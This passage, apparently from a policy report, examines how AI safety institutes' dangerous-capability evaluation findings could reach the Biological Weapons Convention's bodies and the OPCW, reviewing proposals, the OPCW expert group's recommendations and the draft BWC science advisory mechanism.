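INHR also does not specify how often the contacts should talk or how serious a finding must be before they do. Its earlier points would at least give them material to discuss. Governments would make safety evaluations of the most capable models routine, build their own teams to probe models for dangerous abilities, and share guidelines on when a developer should act on a result. INHR sensibly cautions that testers should not confirm a danger in the laboratory if doing so could create a dangerous organism.

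### The Paris workshop

Ten months earlier, on 11 February 2025, NTI and the research organisation RAND held a workshop on biological risk during the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 25 people attended from AI safety institutes, developers, governments and the biosecurity field. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) summarises the discussion. The participants came from advanced industrial economies, a much narrower group than the BWC's membership. They answered questionnaires beforehand and then met for three sessions, on risk thresholds, research priorities and cooperation.

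They strongly supported "if-then" rules, which set a response before anyone knows the test result. For example, a developer might promise to add a specific safeguard before release if a model scores above a set threshold on a biology test. Such rules are useful because nobody has to calculate the overall risk first.

The same approach could determine when to tell other governments, although the published summary applies it only to reducing risk. An institute could agree with its government that if a model crosses a stated threshold, the contact point will be told within a week. Nobody would then have to decide, under pressure from a developer about to launch a product, whether a result was bad enough to report. This would suit AI better than an annual report, because developers do not time model releases to diplomatic schedules.

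The participants also wanted "privacy-preserving" information sharing between AI and biosecurity specialists, to give early warning. This generally means that recipients learn what they need without seeing the underlying confidential material. An institute might confirm that a model had passed an agreed threshold without disclosing the test questions or the model's answers. The summary does not specify how the information would be shared or who would receive it.

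A RAND project page lists eight proposed actions. They include finding focal points for cooperation through organisations such as the World Health Organization (WHO) and UN institutes, and forming "coalitions of the willing" so that interested governments can start without waiting for the rest. According to NTI, participants also discussed expanding the international network of AI safety institutes and bringing the institutes into the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI founded in 2024. The Forum already had an expert group on evaluations. Writing for NTI, Teran reported that the group called in October 2024 for shared ways of having third parties test models.

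None of these accounts includes the BWC or the OPCW in the follow-up. RAND's page says the BWC predates current AI capabilities and is poorly suited to them. That may explain why the participants looked elsewhere, but a treaty office will not become better suited if it never hears from the institutes.

### A standing forum after Asilomar

The most ambitious proposal for a new institution came from a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 8 and 9 April 2026. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genetic material. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, invited more than 100 people from universities, governments, US national laboratories and the AI industry to the 2026 meeting to discuss nuclear and biological weapons.

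The organisers published seven principles in June. They adopted the text themselves, based on the discussions, so it doesn't commit the developers who attended. Under the fourth principle, developers should assess new AI abilities before release, consider whether these lower the practical barriers to weapons, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*). The principle doesn't require them to tell anyone what they find. The sixth principle calls for international collaboration in line with the BWC and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

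The organisers explained their main institutional idea separately in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026). They want a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts jointly decide which new AI abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They argue that developers will often notice an ability first, but that people who know weapons and conflict are needed to judge whether it creates a real danger.

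Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, say the forum should strengthen the existing treaties, not bypass them. They argue for working outside the treaty meetings because the need for consensus makes those meetings slow. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators deleted every reference to AI from the draft, and the conference still failed to agree on a final document. A forum without treaty status faces no such veto, but it also cannot compel developers to disclose anything or governments to heed its advice.

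According to Shaw and colleagues, several leading AI companies and some states support continuing the process, though the article does not name them. The second conference is due in April 2027, with UNIDIR as a partner. UNIDIR's involvement could matter more for the BWC than any of the principles, because it already works with the ISU on online technical briefings for members, including *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026). People who attend both the conference and the briefings could pass on to BWC delegates a finding that developers discussed at Asilomar. But AI can change a lot in the year between conferences, so a standing forum would need to meet, or at least exchange messages, much more often.

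The Asilomar process does not cover chemical weapons. Shaw and colleagues suggest that OPCW inspectors could use digital replicas of sensitive sites to prepare for visits. The OPCW would be using AI in its own work, but it would not learn what new models can do.

### Specific proposals and general calls

The proposal that involves the treaty bodies most directly comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) suggests a joint working group, run by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and other UN bodies, to coordinate work on AI under the CWC, the BWC, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Ovink works for the Office for Disarmament Affairs, but the paper does not give the office's official view.

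The ISU belongs to the same UN office, so its participation would be easy to arrange. The OPCW is a separate organisation and could decline. Boulanin and colleagues note that expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear risks is scattered across several international bodies, and that none of the UN entities handling AI can deal with the whole subject. They also suggest that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, could help countries that cannot afford their own institute pool testing resources. None of this requires a new treaty or agency, which is a major advantage. But the joint group would coordinate the bodies' own work, and the paper gives no procedure for an institute to send the group a result.

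Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, prefers intelligence channels. He wants the United States to build the capability to monitor biological threats, including online collaboration on dangerous open models, which anyone can download and modify. This work would mainly involve allies but could include exchanges with China. He argues that such models endanger every country, whoever made them. His proposal is similar to INHR's point 20, with one government taking the lead.

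Adan and colleagues proposed an observer tier that could have admitted treaty bodies to the network of AI safety institutes. They also proposed an information clearing house within the network, with secure procedures like those that national financial intelligence units use to exchange information.

| Proposal | Who would share | With whom | How often | Under whose authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
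| INHR: contact points | One agency per country | Its counterparts abroad | Not stated | Each government |
| Attal-Juncqua and colleagues: Paris workshop | AI and biosecurity specialists | Each other | Not stated | Voluntary |
| Herzog and colleagues: standing forum | Developers | Outside security experts | Not stated; conferences in April 2026 and April 2027 | Voluntary |
| Boulanin and colleagues: joint working group | Bodies working under four treaties | Each other | Not stated | UN disarmament office |
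| Goldsmith: threat monitoring | US government | Allies, possibly China | Not stated | US government |
| Adan and colleagues: clearing house | AI safety institutes | Each other | Not stated | The network's members |

None of the six proposals would have an AI safety institute send its findings to the BWC's Implementation Support Unit, the BWC Working Group or the OPCW. In March 2026, the OPCW published recommendations from its own expert group on AI (OPCW, 2026).

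Other texts are even more general. In July 2025, NTI published a statement in which experts called on governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop safeguards together (NTI 2025). NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* more concretely recommends that governments found AI safety institutes and that international partners develop best practices through a global platform. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended more money and staff for the BWC's implementing arm, along with new ways of sharing information. That office has a staff of five, who couldn't do much with a stream of technical findings even if the procedure for sending them were good.

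Doubts about the BWC probably explain part of the gap. After an exercise for senior officials and other leaders at the Munich Security Conference, NTI (2025) concluded that institutions like the BWC lack the capabilities and agility for this problem. Goldsmith says the Convention is under-resourced and rests on outdated assumptions. These criticisms are fair, but they concern the BWC's ability to act on a finding, which demands far more of it than telling its members about one.

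### One result on its way to Geneva

To illustrate the contact-point model, suppose that a country has followed INHR's advice and that its AI safety institute runs an uplift study in January 2027 on an AI model already on sale. Eighty beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task, which experts chose because it resembles a difficult stage of weapons work. Ten of the 40 who have only a search engine succeed (25 per cent), compared with 22 of the 40 who also have the AI model (55 per cent). The uplift is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The AI model almost certainly helped, but the true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

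The institute must decide whether to report this now or repeat the study first. A second study would take months, but a false alarm would damage the institute's reputation. It must also check whether its agreement with the developer lets it name the model to other parts of government. It decides to report, and sends the contact point the model's name and the figures but no description of the task.

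The contact point has to work out what the result means outside the laboratory. Its staff ask biologists whether the task resembles an obstacle an attacker would face, and ask the security agencies whether they know of anyone attempting such an attack. They must also decide who else to tell. They could call their counterparts in a few other countries the same afternoon, which may be the most useful step if the model is sold worldwide. Bringing in the foreign ministry is a separate decision, and the security agencies may insist on removing the model's name and the figures first.

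The foreign ministry then has to decide whether the finding is a matter for the treaty. The government's duty of prevention under Article IV of the BWC gives it good reason to take the finding seriously. If the developer is a domestic company, the government also has a reason to keep quiet, because other members may ask why the model is still on sale. The ministry can tell its allies, all the members or nobody.

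If the ministry chooses all the members, the delegation in Geneva must find an occasion to present the finding. The BWC Working Group will have finished its sessions, and a single objection could keep the finding off the agenda of a later meeting. The delegation could hold an online briefing or a side event, ask the ISU to circulate a note, or wait for the Review Conference.

By then the message might have changed like this:

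| From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Institute | Contact point | With this model, beginners' success on one task rose from 25 to 55 per cent, give or take 20 points |
| Contact point | Foreign ministry | In one controlled test, a model now on sale gave beginners substantial help |
| Foreign ministry | Delegation | Recent tests suggest that AI can help beginners with some laboratory work |
| Delegation | BWC members | AI may make biology easier to misuse, and members should discuss it |

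The final version contains only what any delegate could have read in a newspaper. It omits the size of the study, the type of test and the margin of error, although none of these would help anyone make a weapon. The institute could guard against this by writing a short public version at the start and asking the other offices to pass it on unchanged. It might read, "In a controlled test with 80 beginners, an AI model clearly improved success on a harmless laboratory task. The size of the effect is uncertain."

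Each of the four offices can also stop the message. If each passed on 70 per cent of such findings, about one in four would reach the members. If each also took three weeks, a finding would take 12 weeks to arrive, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The delegation would therefore do better to describe what current models can do than to warn about one product, which its developer may already have replaced.

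### Whether institutes should stay out of diplomacy

An institute's director could reasonably decline to work with treaty bodies. Adan and colleagues observe that AI safety institutes are unusually technical and focused on safety for government bodies, and they want the network to choose work that suits those strengths. They would leave the question of how much risk is acceptable outside the network, because it depends more on values than on evidence. Treaty meetings deal with many such questions. Diplomats might press an institute to strengthen a finding before a conference or weaken it afterwards, and either would damage the institute's scientific reputation.

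An institute that takes part in diplomacy could also lose the consent it needs from developers to test their models. If a hostile delegation quoted a test result in Geneva, the next company might refuse testing.

Supporters of closer links can answer that an institute need not negotiate. It can record what it tested, what it found and how confident it is, and leave the rest to the contact point and the foreign ministry. Adan and colleagues themselves want the network to lend technical expertise to wider international forums and gain some of their legitimacy in return. Shaw and colleagues add that developers, governments and security experts each have only part of the relevant knowledge. An institute can measure how much a model helps a beginner with a task, but it may not know whether the task matters to a real weapons programme. Keeping the result among AI specialists would protect their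 neutrality but leave that question, the most important one, unanswered.

This answer works well if the contact point is a separate office, but less well if a government gives the job to the institute. INHR's wording would allow that, and it will be tempting because the experts already work there. The same people might then test a company's model and answer foreign governments' questions about it. A large country could avoid this with two or three officials in another department, but a small one may not have them to spare.

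A separate office would not reassure developers, because they object to results leaving the government at all, whichever official sends them. An institute could address this by agreeing with the developer before testing on what it may pass on, such as the type of test and the general result without the model's name. Some developers would refuse even this. The institute would then have to choose between testing the model in confidence and not testing it, and most institutes would probably choose to test.

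## The OPCW's expert group on AI

The OPCW has gone further than the BWC's small office in involving AI specialists in its work. Between 2024 and 2026 it met AI experts, co-hosted a conference and a workshop, and set up an expert group that made 16 recommendations, four of which concern contact with outsiders such as AI developers. None would create a regular way for AI safety institutes or developers to send test results to the OPCW, although some of the group's members had wanted to coordinate with the institutes.

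### From a two-day meeting to a working group

The Scientific Advisory Board was following AI before chatbots became popular. It discussed the subject at a workshop in Brazil in 2017, gave it a section in a 2018 report to member states, and spent two days on AI in chemistry in June 2022. In 2023 it advised the OPCW to closely watch both the opportunities and the risks of AI-assisted chemistry.

On 22 and 23 April 2024, the Director-General met ten experts to learn what AI could do in chemistry and where it was heading, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of the OPCW's expert group. Two of the ten already sat on the Scientific Advisory Board. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with AI and existential risks, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and the consultancy Accenture among the participants. A leading AI developer therefore took part from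 the start, though the meeting was about the technology in general.

In July the Director-General told the Executive Council, the group of member states that oversees the OPCW between annual conferences, that he would set up a working group on AI. The OPCW's staff, called the secretariat, also launched a research challenge that month and later chose four projects on identifying chemicals and tracing their origin. The European Union and the United Kingdom fund the challenge, according to *What are the initiatives of OPCW to free the world*, an article on a website about The Hague.

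Morocco and the OPCW then hosted a conference on AI and the CWC in Rabat from 22 to 24 October 2024. It drew 190 people from governments, international and non-governmental organisations, universities and the chemical industry. They represented 46 States Parties, fewer than a quarter of the treaty's members.

China then co-organised a workshop in Shanghai from 17 to 20 June 2025, with 39 participants from 28 States Parties. The OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) describes the event as the secretariat's first AI training programme for member states. Experts gave 13 presentations, using China's rules as the case study on AI governance, and demonstrated an online tool that plans how to make chemical compounds. Participants also discussed how easier access to such tools could help terrorists. The secretariat plans to hold a similar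 event every year, mainly for developing countries. An AI safety institute could easily give a talk at these events to officials who regulate chemicals in their own countries.

### Who took part

The Temporary Working Group on AI (the AI group) worked from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its 15 members, three of them from the Scientific Advisory Board, represented 14 States Parties. Eight members worked at universities, two at military institutions, four at companies or other suppliers of chemical information and technology, and one at a Chinese state research academy. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of Accenture chaired the group, and Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco was vice-chair.

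The group held an informal session in January and its first official meeting from 9 to 11 April, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025). It met again in Shanghai in June, a week after the workshop for member states, and at an OPCW site in September. The members also met online regularly between March and November. The European Union and the United States paid for the group's activities, and China hosted the June meeting. Very few discussions of AI and weapons have had support from all three.

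Google DeepMind was the only leading developer of general-purpose AI models with a member in the group. That member, Michael Kuiper, led the subgroup on chemical synthesis and automated laboratories, and his colleague Joana Iljazi spoke at the April meeting. IBM and the chip company Nvidia also sent speakers. The report's annexes name nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or any AI safety institute. The group used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help draft the report.

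Guest speakers can bring evaluation findings to an OPCW committee, and the group could easily have invited an institute to do so. The group's terms of reference provided for guest speakers from every region. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent Paul Schneeweiss to explain how its nuclear inspectors use AI, and his talk influenced several of the recommendations. Another guest, Mariella Steinöcker of the Vienna University of Technology, presented something close to a capability evaluation. According to the agenda in the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), she spoke about how well AI plans routes to the starting materials for chemicals that the CWC had recently put under control.

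### Four recommendations on outside contact

The group published its report in March 2026. Recommendations 3 to 6 come under the heading "Outreach and engagement".

Recommendation 3 is the most likely of the four to bring evaluation findings to the OPCW. The secretariat would strengthen its ties with outside organisations whose work fits its mandate, so that it stays informed about AI and notices subjects that need attention. The group's examples are AI ethics and safety frameworks, UN bodies, other international organisations, governments and non-governmental groups. An AI safety institute would fit this description, as would the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share information on safety. But the recommendation names neither, and the secretariat could fulfil it by reading frameworks, which are usually documents, and attending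 conferences.

Under recommendation 4, the secretariat would keep a list of companies and other suppliers of AI tools for planning chemical synthesis. Many of these tools work backwards from a target molecule to simpler chemicals that could produce it, a method called retrosynthesis. A chemist who wants to make a new painkiller might use one to compare several routes before trying any in the laboratory. The secretariat would pay special attention to tools that anyone can use without proving who they are. Staff would then contact the suppliers, explain the risks under the CWC and encourage them to adopt safeguards.

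From the list, the OPCW would learn who offers which tools, on what terms and with which protections, but not necessarily what the tools can do. The OPCW report discusses "red-flag" tests, which are capability evaluations in which a supplier checks before release whether a tool gives significant help with serious misuse. The recommendation does not include asking suppliers to run these tests or share the results. Staff could fix this by adding two columns to the list, one for whether the supplier has tested the tool and one for a general account of what it found.

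A narrow reading of recommendation 4 would also leave out the best-known AI models. A general-purpose chatbot can help with chemistry, but few people would call it a synthesis-planning platform. But the group's wording includes "related computational chemistry solutions", so the secretariat could probably add the large developers.

Recommendation 5 calls for partnerships with AI and chemistry communities, publishers and scientific journals to create a dialogue between AI developers, chemists and arms control experts. Developers would learn about the CWC, the risks that AI creates under it and the work of the OPCW. The group does not mention what the OPCW would learn from developers. The plan would mainly raise awareness outside the OPCW, which is worth doing because an engineer who has never heard of the organisation won't think of calling it about a worrying test result.

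Under Recommendation 6, the OPCW would also share information, this time with governments. It would write a list of signs of AI misuse so that national authorities can recognise them. The group's examples include acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, unusual patterns of questions on synthesis platforms, and anonymous access for sensitive queries. Experts from member states might develop the list at a series of workshops.

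A national authority can investigate a suspicious purchase of chemicals, but normally only the company can see what people type into its software. The workshops would therefore need people from AI companies as well as governments, and someone would have to decide where a company should report what it sees. The recommendation leaves both points open. It also concerns catching misuse by particular people, while an evaluation is meant to find out what a model could do before anyone misuses it.

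CAISI, the American AI safety institute, contributed to this part of the report without attending a meeting. Its draft guidance on misuse is one of the sources for the list of signs. The group could use this guidance because it was public, but someone would have had to give the group any unpublished test results from the institute.

To see how the four recommendations would work together, suppose an institute discovers in 2027 that a new chatbot is much better than earlier ones at planning how to make complicated but harmless molecules. OPCW staff might hear about this at a conference they attend under recommendation 3, or from the developer if a partnership under recommendation 5 has gone well, but nobody would be obliged to tell them. The list of suppliers would probably not help, and the signs of misuse would matter only after someone had started to misuse the model.

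Recommendation 1, on monitoring, offers a better route. Under it, the OPCW would keep following AI now that the group has finished, through staff assessments, expert meetings or small focus groups of the Scientific Advisory Board. The institute could present its result at any of these meetings. Recommendation 2 is stronger, with "systematic engagement" with developers and regular technical assessments, but it covers only automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments with little human help.

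The OPCW will need such information if it carries out recommendation 15, a training programme to inform member states about the latest AI capabilities. AI safety institutes would be a better source than the news reports and company announcements that staff could otherwise use, because the institutes test the models themselves and don't sell AI products.

### What the group left out

The group's members considered several stronger ideas during 2025 that did not reach the final recommendations. These ideas appear in the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) and the summary of the September meeting.

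| Idea | Raised in | Nearest final recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent AI unit under the Scientific Advisory Board | June | Hire AI specialists; possibly form focus groups of the board |
| A consortium on AI and the CWC | June | Build partnerships with developers, chemists and publishers |
| Systems for monitoring AI applications with harmful uses | June | Follow developments in AI; write a list of signs of misuse |
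| Work with developers to watch for misuse, in line with AI safety institutes | September | Build partnerships that make developers more aware of the CWC |

The subgroup on data prediction, led by Keunhong Jeong of the Korea Military Academy, is the most relevant to evaluation. It wanted the OPCW to engage with developers of generative AI and watch for misuse, such as using a model to generate chemicals that the CWC controls. Its members said this work should "align with the work of emerging global AI safety institutes". They also considered how the CWC could build on the institutes, industry self-regulation and international collaborations to set limits on high-risk AI applications.

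The recommendations no longer include the advice to align with the institutes. The OPCW report's background section has one sentence on the British AI Security Institute and mentions the networks for AI safety science that grew out of the AI summits. Recommendation 5 still includes talking to developers, but the purpose is now to raise awareness rather than to watch for misuse.

The change may have an innocent explanation. In September the members agreed to remove duplication and conflicting language from their drafts, and the group then had to reach consensus on each recommendation. The sentence about institutes was part of a long list and concerned long-term work. Some members may also have worried that the OPCW had no authority to monitor AI companies. The recommendations now name journals and software suppliers as groups for the secretariat to contact, but not the government bodies that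 test AI models, although Recommendation 3 is broad enough to let the secretariat contact those bodies too.

### After the report

The AI group's recommendations are not binding. The group was part of the Scientific Advisory Board, which considers its findings and passes advice to the Director-General. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, by Mousannif and the board's secretary, Peter Hotchkiss, describes the group's analysis as purely scientific and technical, and leaves political questions to the Director-General and the States Parties.

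The Director-General normally answers the board in writing. The OPCW issued his response to the April 2025 session that June, for example. The board scheduled its next session for 5 to 8 May 2026 and was due to receive the summaries of the AI group's meetings. The group's terms of reference let the board and the Director-General decide whether the group should continue after 2025. There is little public evidence of what they decided, or that member states have agreed to adopt the recommendations or pay for them. Sabrina Dallafior has since become Director-General, so she is now responsible for much of the follow-up.

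She could begin several of the outside contacts without new money. Inviting an evaluator to a meeting costs little, and one or two people could start the list of suppliers. The training events for member states seem to be continuing, judging by the OPCW's October 2026 press release on its work with China. The secretariat has also promised a session on AI at its annual meeting with the chemical industry and national authorities.

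It is harder for the secretariat to hire the data scientists, software engineers and other AI specialists that Recommendation 10 asks it to seek. Member states approved the 2026 budget before the report came out. The OPCW is also now short of money, largely because the United States, which had helped pay for the AI group, has not paid its dues.

If three specialists cost EUR 150,000 a year each, the total would be EUR 450,000, or about half of one per cent of the approved budget. The OPCW could easily find that in a normal year, but an organisation that may have to pause some of its core work will have trouble justifying even three new posts for AI. A government that wants the OPCW to understand AI evaluations could lend it a specialist or pay for one. The OPCW said in 2025 that it would welcome contributions from member states to its AI training work.

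### The case for starting with the OPCW

The main reason to start with the OPCW is that its Director-General can act without asking every member state. He created the AI group on his own authority, and no single delegation could have blocked it. The group's work took about 20 months from announcement to final report, while BWC members have spent years negotiating a science body and have not yet set one up.

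The OPCW also has staff who work between meetings. An institute could offer a briefing by writing to the secretary of the Scientific Advisory Board, and staff could follow up with questions a month later. At the BWC, the same offer would go to the much smaller ISU.

The OPCW also has long experience with companies. Chemical firms have declared their activities and admitted its inspectors since the 1990s, under secrecy rules that both sides know. AI developers have different worries, but the secretariat could draw on that experience when dealing with a nervous company. Google DeepMind has let its staff take part in the AI group's work, which suggests that at least one large developer is comfortable with some contact.

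Finally, the OPCW can pass information to the national authorities, whereas a diplomat in Geneva would first have to find out which ministry to contact. If evaluations showed that AI had made one kind of chemical work much easier, these authorities could check whether their controls still covered the right chemicals and suppliers.

The best argument against these proposals is in the OPCW report, where the group accepts that regulating how people misuse AI lies outside the organisation's mandate. The OPCW cannot order a developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model, and a member state could object if staff seemed to be trying. This is a good reason to keep the OPCW's role modest, but staff can hear a briefing from an evaluator without regulating anyone. The group also wanted the OPCW to join discussions of AI governance, and suggested that it might contribute to certification standards for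 preventing misuse in chemistry.

A more serious difficulty is that the OPCW mostly wants AI for its own work. Eight of the 16 recommendations come under verification, organisational readiness and training. They include software to read declarations, a secure chatbot for staff and virtual-reality training for inspectors. The report has a table of ten virtual and augmented reality products but only one sentence on the British institute. The terms of reference encouraged this focus, since none of their six technical areas was the testing of general-purpose AI models.

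The OPCW has good reasons for these priorities. About 90 states submit declarations, which range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, sometimes on paper or handwritten, which staff have to enter by hand. This takes time and leads to mistakes. Any data scientist the OPCW manages to hire will probably spend the first few years on this problem and have little time to read system cards.

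The group did propose a role that could include following outside evaluations. It wants about five to ten of the OPCW's existing specialists to get advanced AI training and act as liaisons between the technical staff and everyone else. They would help plan the OPCW's own AI projects and check the results. Having one or two of them also follow outside evaluations would cost very little, and they would already know enough chemistry to see when a result mattered.

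Another objection is that, although the OPCW is the easier partner, there are so few chemical tests of AI models that an institute might have little to present after the first briefing. The OPCW could help by letting its chemists advise institutes that want to design such tests.

According to the OPCW summary, Kuiper's subgroup found in June 2025 that publicly available synthesis-planning tools typically pointed users to routes already in the scientific literature, and that judging whether a new route would work still required deep human expertise. In September the subgroup added that making and handling toxic chemicals in automated laboratories still took substantial human work. These observations are more than a year old, and AI has improved quickly since then, so someone should check whether they still hold. The OPCW would learn much more from an uplift study than from a model's score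 on a chemistry exam. The study would use harmless chemicals and test whether AI helps people with modest training tell good plans from bad ones.

The OPCW could also use some results from biological evaluations, because toxins fall under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. An earlier temporary group of its Scientific Advisory Board was devoted to how to analyse them. If an evaluator found that a model was unusually helpful with toxins, the finding would be relevant to both treaties. Results on viruses and bacteria, which make up a large part of what developers and institutes now test, would fall outside the OPCW's remit.

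Another report like the group's would also be a poor way to deliver findings. The overview of the leading language models that Kuiper gave members in June 2025 was nine months old when the report appeared. A short briefing once or twice a year, with a call in between if something serious came up, would keep up with AI better. The Scientific Advisory Board could host the first briefing under recommendation 1, without a new mandate or a vote. The biological findings would still need a way to reach BWC members.

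## The proposed science advisory mechanism for the BWC

BWC members have been negotiating a science advisory mechanism since 2023 but have not yet set it up. It would be the natural body in Geneva to receive findings on viruses and bacteria. Every State Party could send an expert to its Review Group, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 people would do more detailed work. AI safety institutes and developers could take part in several ways, but nearly all depend on a government or the mechanism's chair, and a finding could take more than a year to reach BWC members.

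The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Chair submitted that October, contains a full set of rules for the mechanism. Delegates revised the rules in February and August 2026, and the ISU circulated the latest version, Rev.7, on 27 August.

### From a theme to a report

The mechanism's work would start with a broad theme, such as AI and the life sciences. Under the October draft, a Review Conference chooses the themes, and the annual Meeting of States Parties can assign specific topics within them. Individual countries and the mechanism may propose topics.

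Under this arrangement, if the 2027 conference left AI out of its themes, the members might have to wait until 2032 to add it. A newer version, which Meyer read aloud in August, would let the Review Group discuss any other topic that States Parties approve. On the last day of that session, delegates agreed on revised wording about topics.

The Review Group would meet for four days a year and produce a broad review of its assigned topics. BWC meetings in Geneva run for six hours a day, so if all 189 members sent an expert, each would have less than eight minutes to speak. That is enough time to learn what each country is worried about, but not to examine a developer's system card. The group is valuable mainly because every country can take part, including those without an AI institute.

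The Reporting Committee would discuss the same topics at two three-day meetings, which would give each of its 25 members almost an hour and a half to speak. It would then write a report with findings and recommendations. In August delegates agreed that the committee could also hold informal online meetings as often as necessary. This would be valuable for AI, because an evaluator could explain a new result to the committee without waiting for the next meeting in Geneva.

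Under the October draft, both bodies would adopt their texts by consensus, but the texts would include minority views. Suppose 22 committee members think an uplift study shows that AI helps beginners in the laboratory, and three think the task was too easy to prove anything. The report could give both opinions. Whether the rules should mention consensus at all is part of a wider dispute that Meyer set aside in August.

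The members could create a temporary working group of up to 15 people, including outsiders, to address a narrow question. How to compare AI evaluations would be a good topic for one. Under the October draft, the mechanism's chair proposes a working group, and it goes ahead unless a country objects in writing. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates later agreed on 60 days' notice before a new group meets, though its members can shorten that period.

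The mechanism could only advise governments, for example that AI had removed an obstacle to misuse. It could not set rules for developers or demand their test results. The October draft also provides for three extra ISU staff to support the mechanism, which would be a large increase for an office with five officers. One of the three could serve as the contact for AI safety institutes.

### Who would choose the experts

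Governments would choose nearly all the members. Each country could nominate one expert in a relevant scientific or technical field to the Review Group. An AI evaluator would qualify, but so would a microbiologist, and most health and foreign ministries know more microbiologists than AI evaluators.

Countries would nominate candidates for the Reporting Committee, and the Review Conference would appoint the members. In February, delegates grew more supportive of a plan in which the mechanism's chair would compile a list in consultation with governments, and the conference would then adopt the list as a whole. In August, they agreed on paragraphs about the committee's composition and how to replace a member who leaves early.

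The October draft describes the committee's members as eminent people from research institutions, universities, biological companies, and defence and military organisations. It gives preference to those who know how the BWC works in practice. A scientist from the British AI Security Institute could probably count as coming from a research institution. An employee of OpenAI or Anthropic fits the list less well, because neither is a biological company in the ordinary sense. Adding AI companies to the list would make their employees clearly eligible.

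The push for regional balance will also limit the number of AI specialists on the committee. Delegates have not agreed on the wording about regional and gender balance, but most want members from all regions. The institutes and leading developers are concentrated in a few countries, which can expect only a handful of the 25 seats. Those countries will also want some of their seats for specialists in disease or vaccines, so one or two AI evaluators would be a good result.

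Members would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments or employers. This would protect scientists whose conclusions displease their governments. An AI safety institute's employee on the committee could explain published tests and give her own opinion of them, but she would still need her employer's permission to discuss anything unpublished.

The rules on conflicts of interest matter more for AI than for most subjects because many AI experts have ties to developers. Under the October draft, each member would disclose any conflict to the mechanism's chair, who would inform the other members. The chair could then ask the member to stay out of a discussion. The chair and vice-chairs could suspend or dismiss a member for serious misconduct.

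By August 2026 the conflict-of-interest rule was weaker. The newer paragraph appears in the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript of the 18 August debate. Under it, members of the Reporting Committee and temporary groups should give the ISU a statement about any activity that could affect their impartiality or the appearance of it. The paragraph does not mention the Review Group. A German delegate noted that negotiators had already deleted earlier wording on consequences.

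Delegates then proposed changes in both directions:

- France wanted the statement before an expert's appointment, so that governments could reconsider.
- Peru wanted the duty to continue throughout the expert's term.
- The United Kingdom suggested that the chair of the relevant body could review the membership of anyone whose statement was incomplete or inaccurate.
- India preferred to encourage statements as a voluntary act of good faith.
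- Russia saw no need for the paragraph and wanted the nominating government to take responsibility.

Peru's addition would be particularly useful for AI, because an evaluator could leave an institute for a developer halfway through a three-year term. A voluntary statement would do little, since the expert with the most valuable shares would have the most reason not to disclose them. But a conflict should not automatically disqualify anyone. As the American delegate argued, experienced people often have conflicts, and disclosure lets others take them into account. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would remove many of the people who have seen how the models behave without safeguards.

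Poland's delegate told the meeting that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has a similar rule, and that he had not seen a government abuse it to attack a member. CBW Events reported no agreement on the paragraph by the end of the August session.

### Ways in for an evaluator

The October draft offers evaluators six ways to contribute, apart from anything they publish themselves.

| Route | Who decides | Main limit |
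|---|---|---|
| Seat in the Review Group | The expert's government | One expert per country |
| Seat on the Reporting Committee | The Review Conference | AI companies are missing from the list of employers |
| Member of a temporary group | The group's chair proposes; any country can object | At most 15 members, all citizens of States Parties |
| Guest expert in a temporary group | That group's chair | By invitation only |
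| Observer, with written views | The mechanism's chair | Prior written approval |
| Working paper | The evaluator's government | Every member can read it |

A committee seat would give an evaluator the most influence. Any member may add an item to the committee's agenda if it falls within the mandate, so an evaluator could put a worrying new test result in front of 24 other scientists without first asking a government. A seat would be hard to get, however, and the next chance after 2027 might not come for several years.

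An invitation to speak would be much easier to get. The chair of a temporary group may invite experts from universities, research institutions, industry and "other relevant organizations", which covers institutes, developers and non-profit testers such as SecureBio. The October draft has no equivalent provision for the Review Group or the Reporting Committee. Their chair could still admit an evaluator as an observer, but an explicit right to invite speakers would avoid disputes over whether an observer may give a presentation. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) calls for this kind of flexibility to bring in outside expertise.

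A draft rule from February would require all observers to be citizens of States Parties. Australia pointed out that some would come from bodies such as the World Health Organization, and delegates asked whether BWC rules should determine whom another organisation sends. The rule would exclude few AI specialists because most countries have joined the treaty, but a developer would have to check candidates' citizenship before choosing whom to send.

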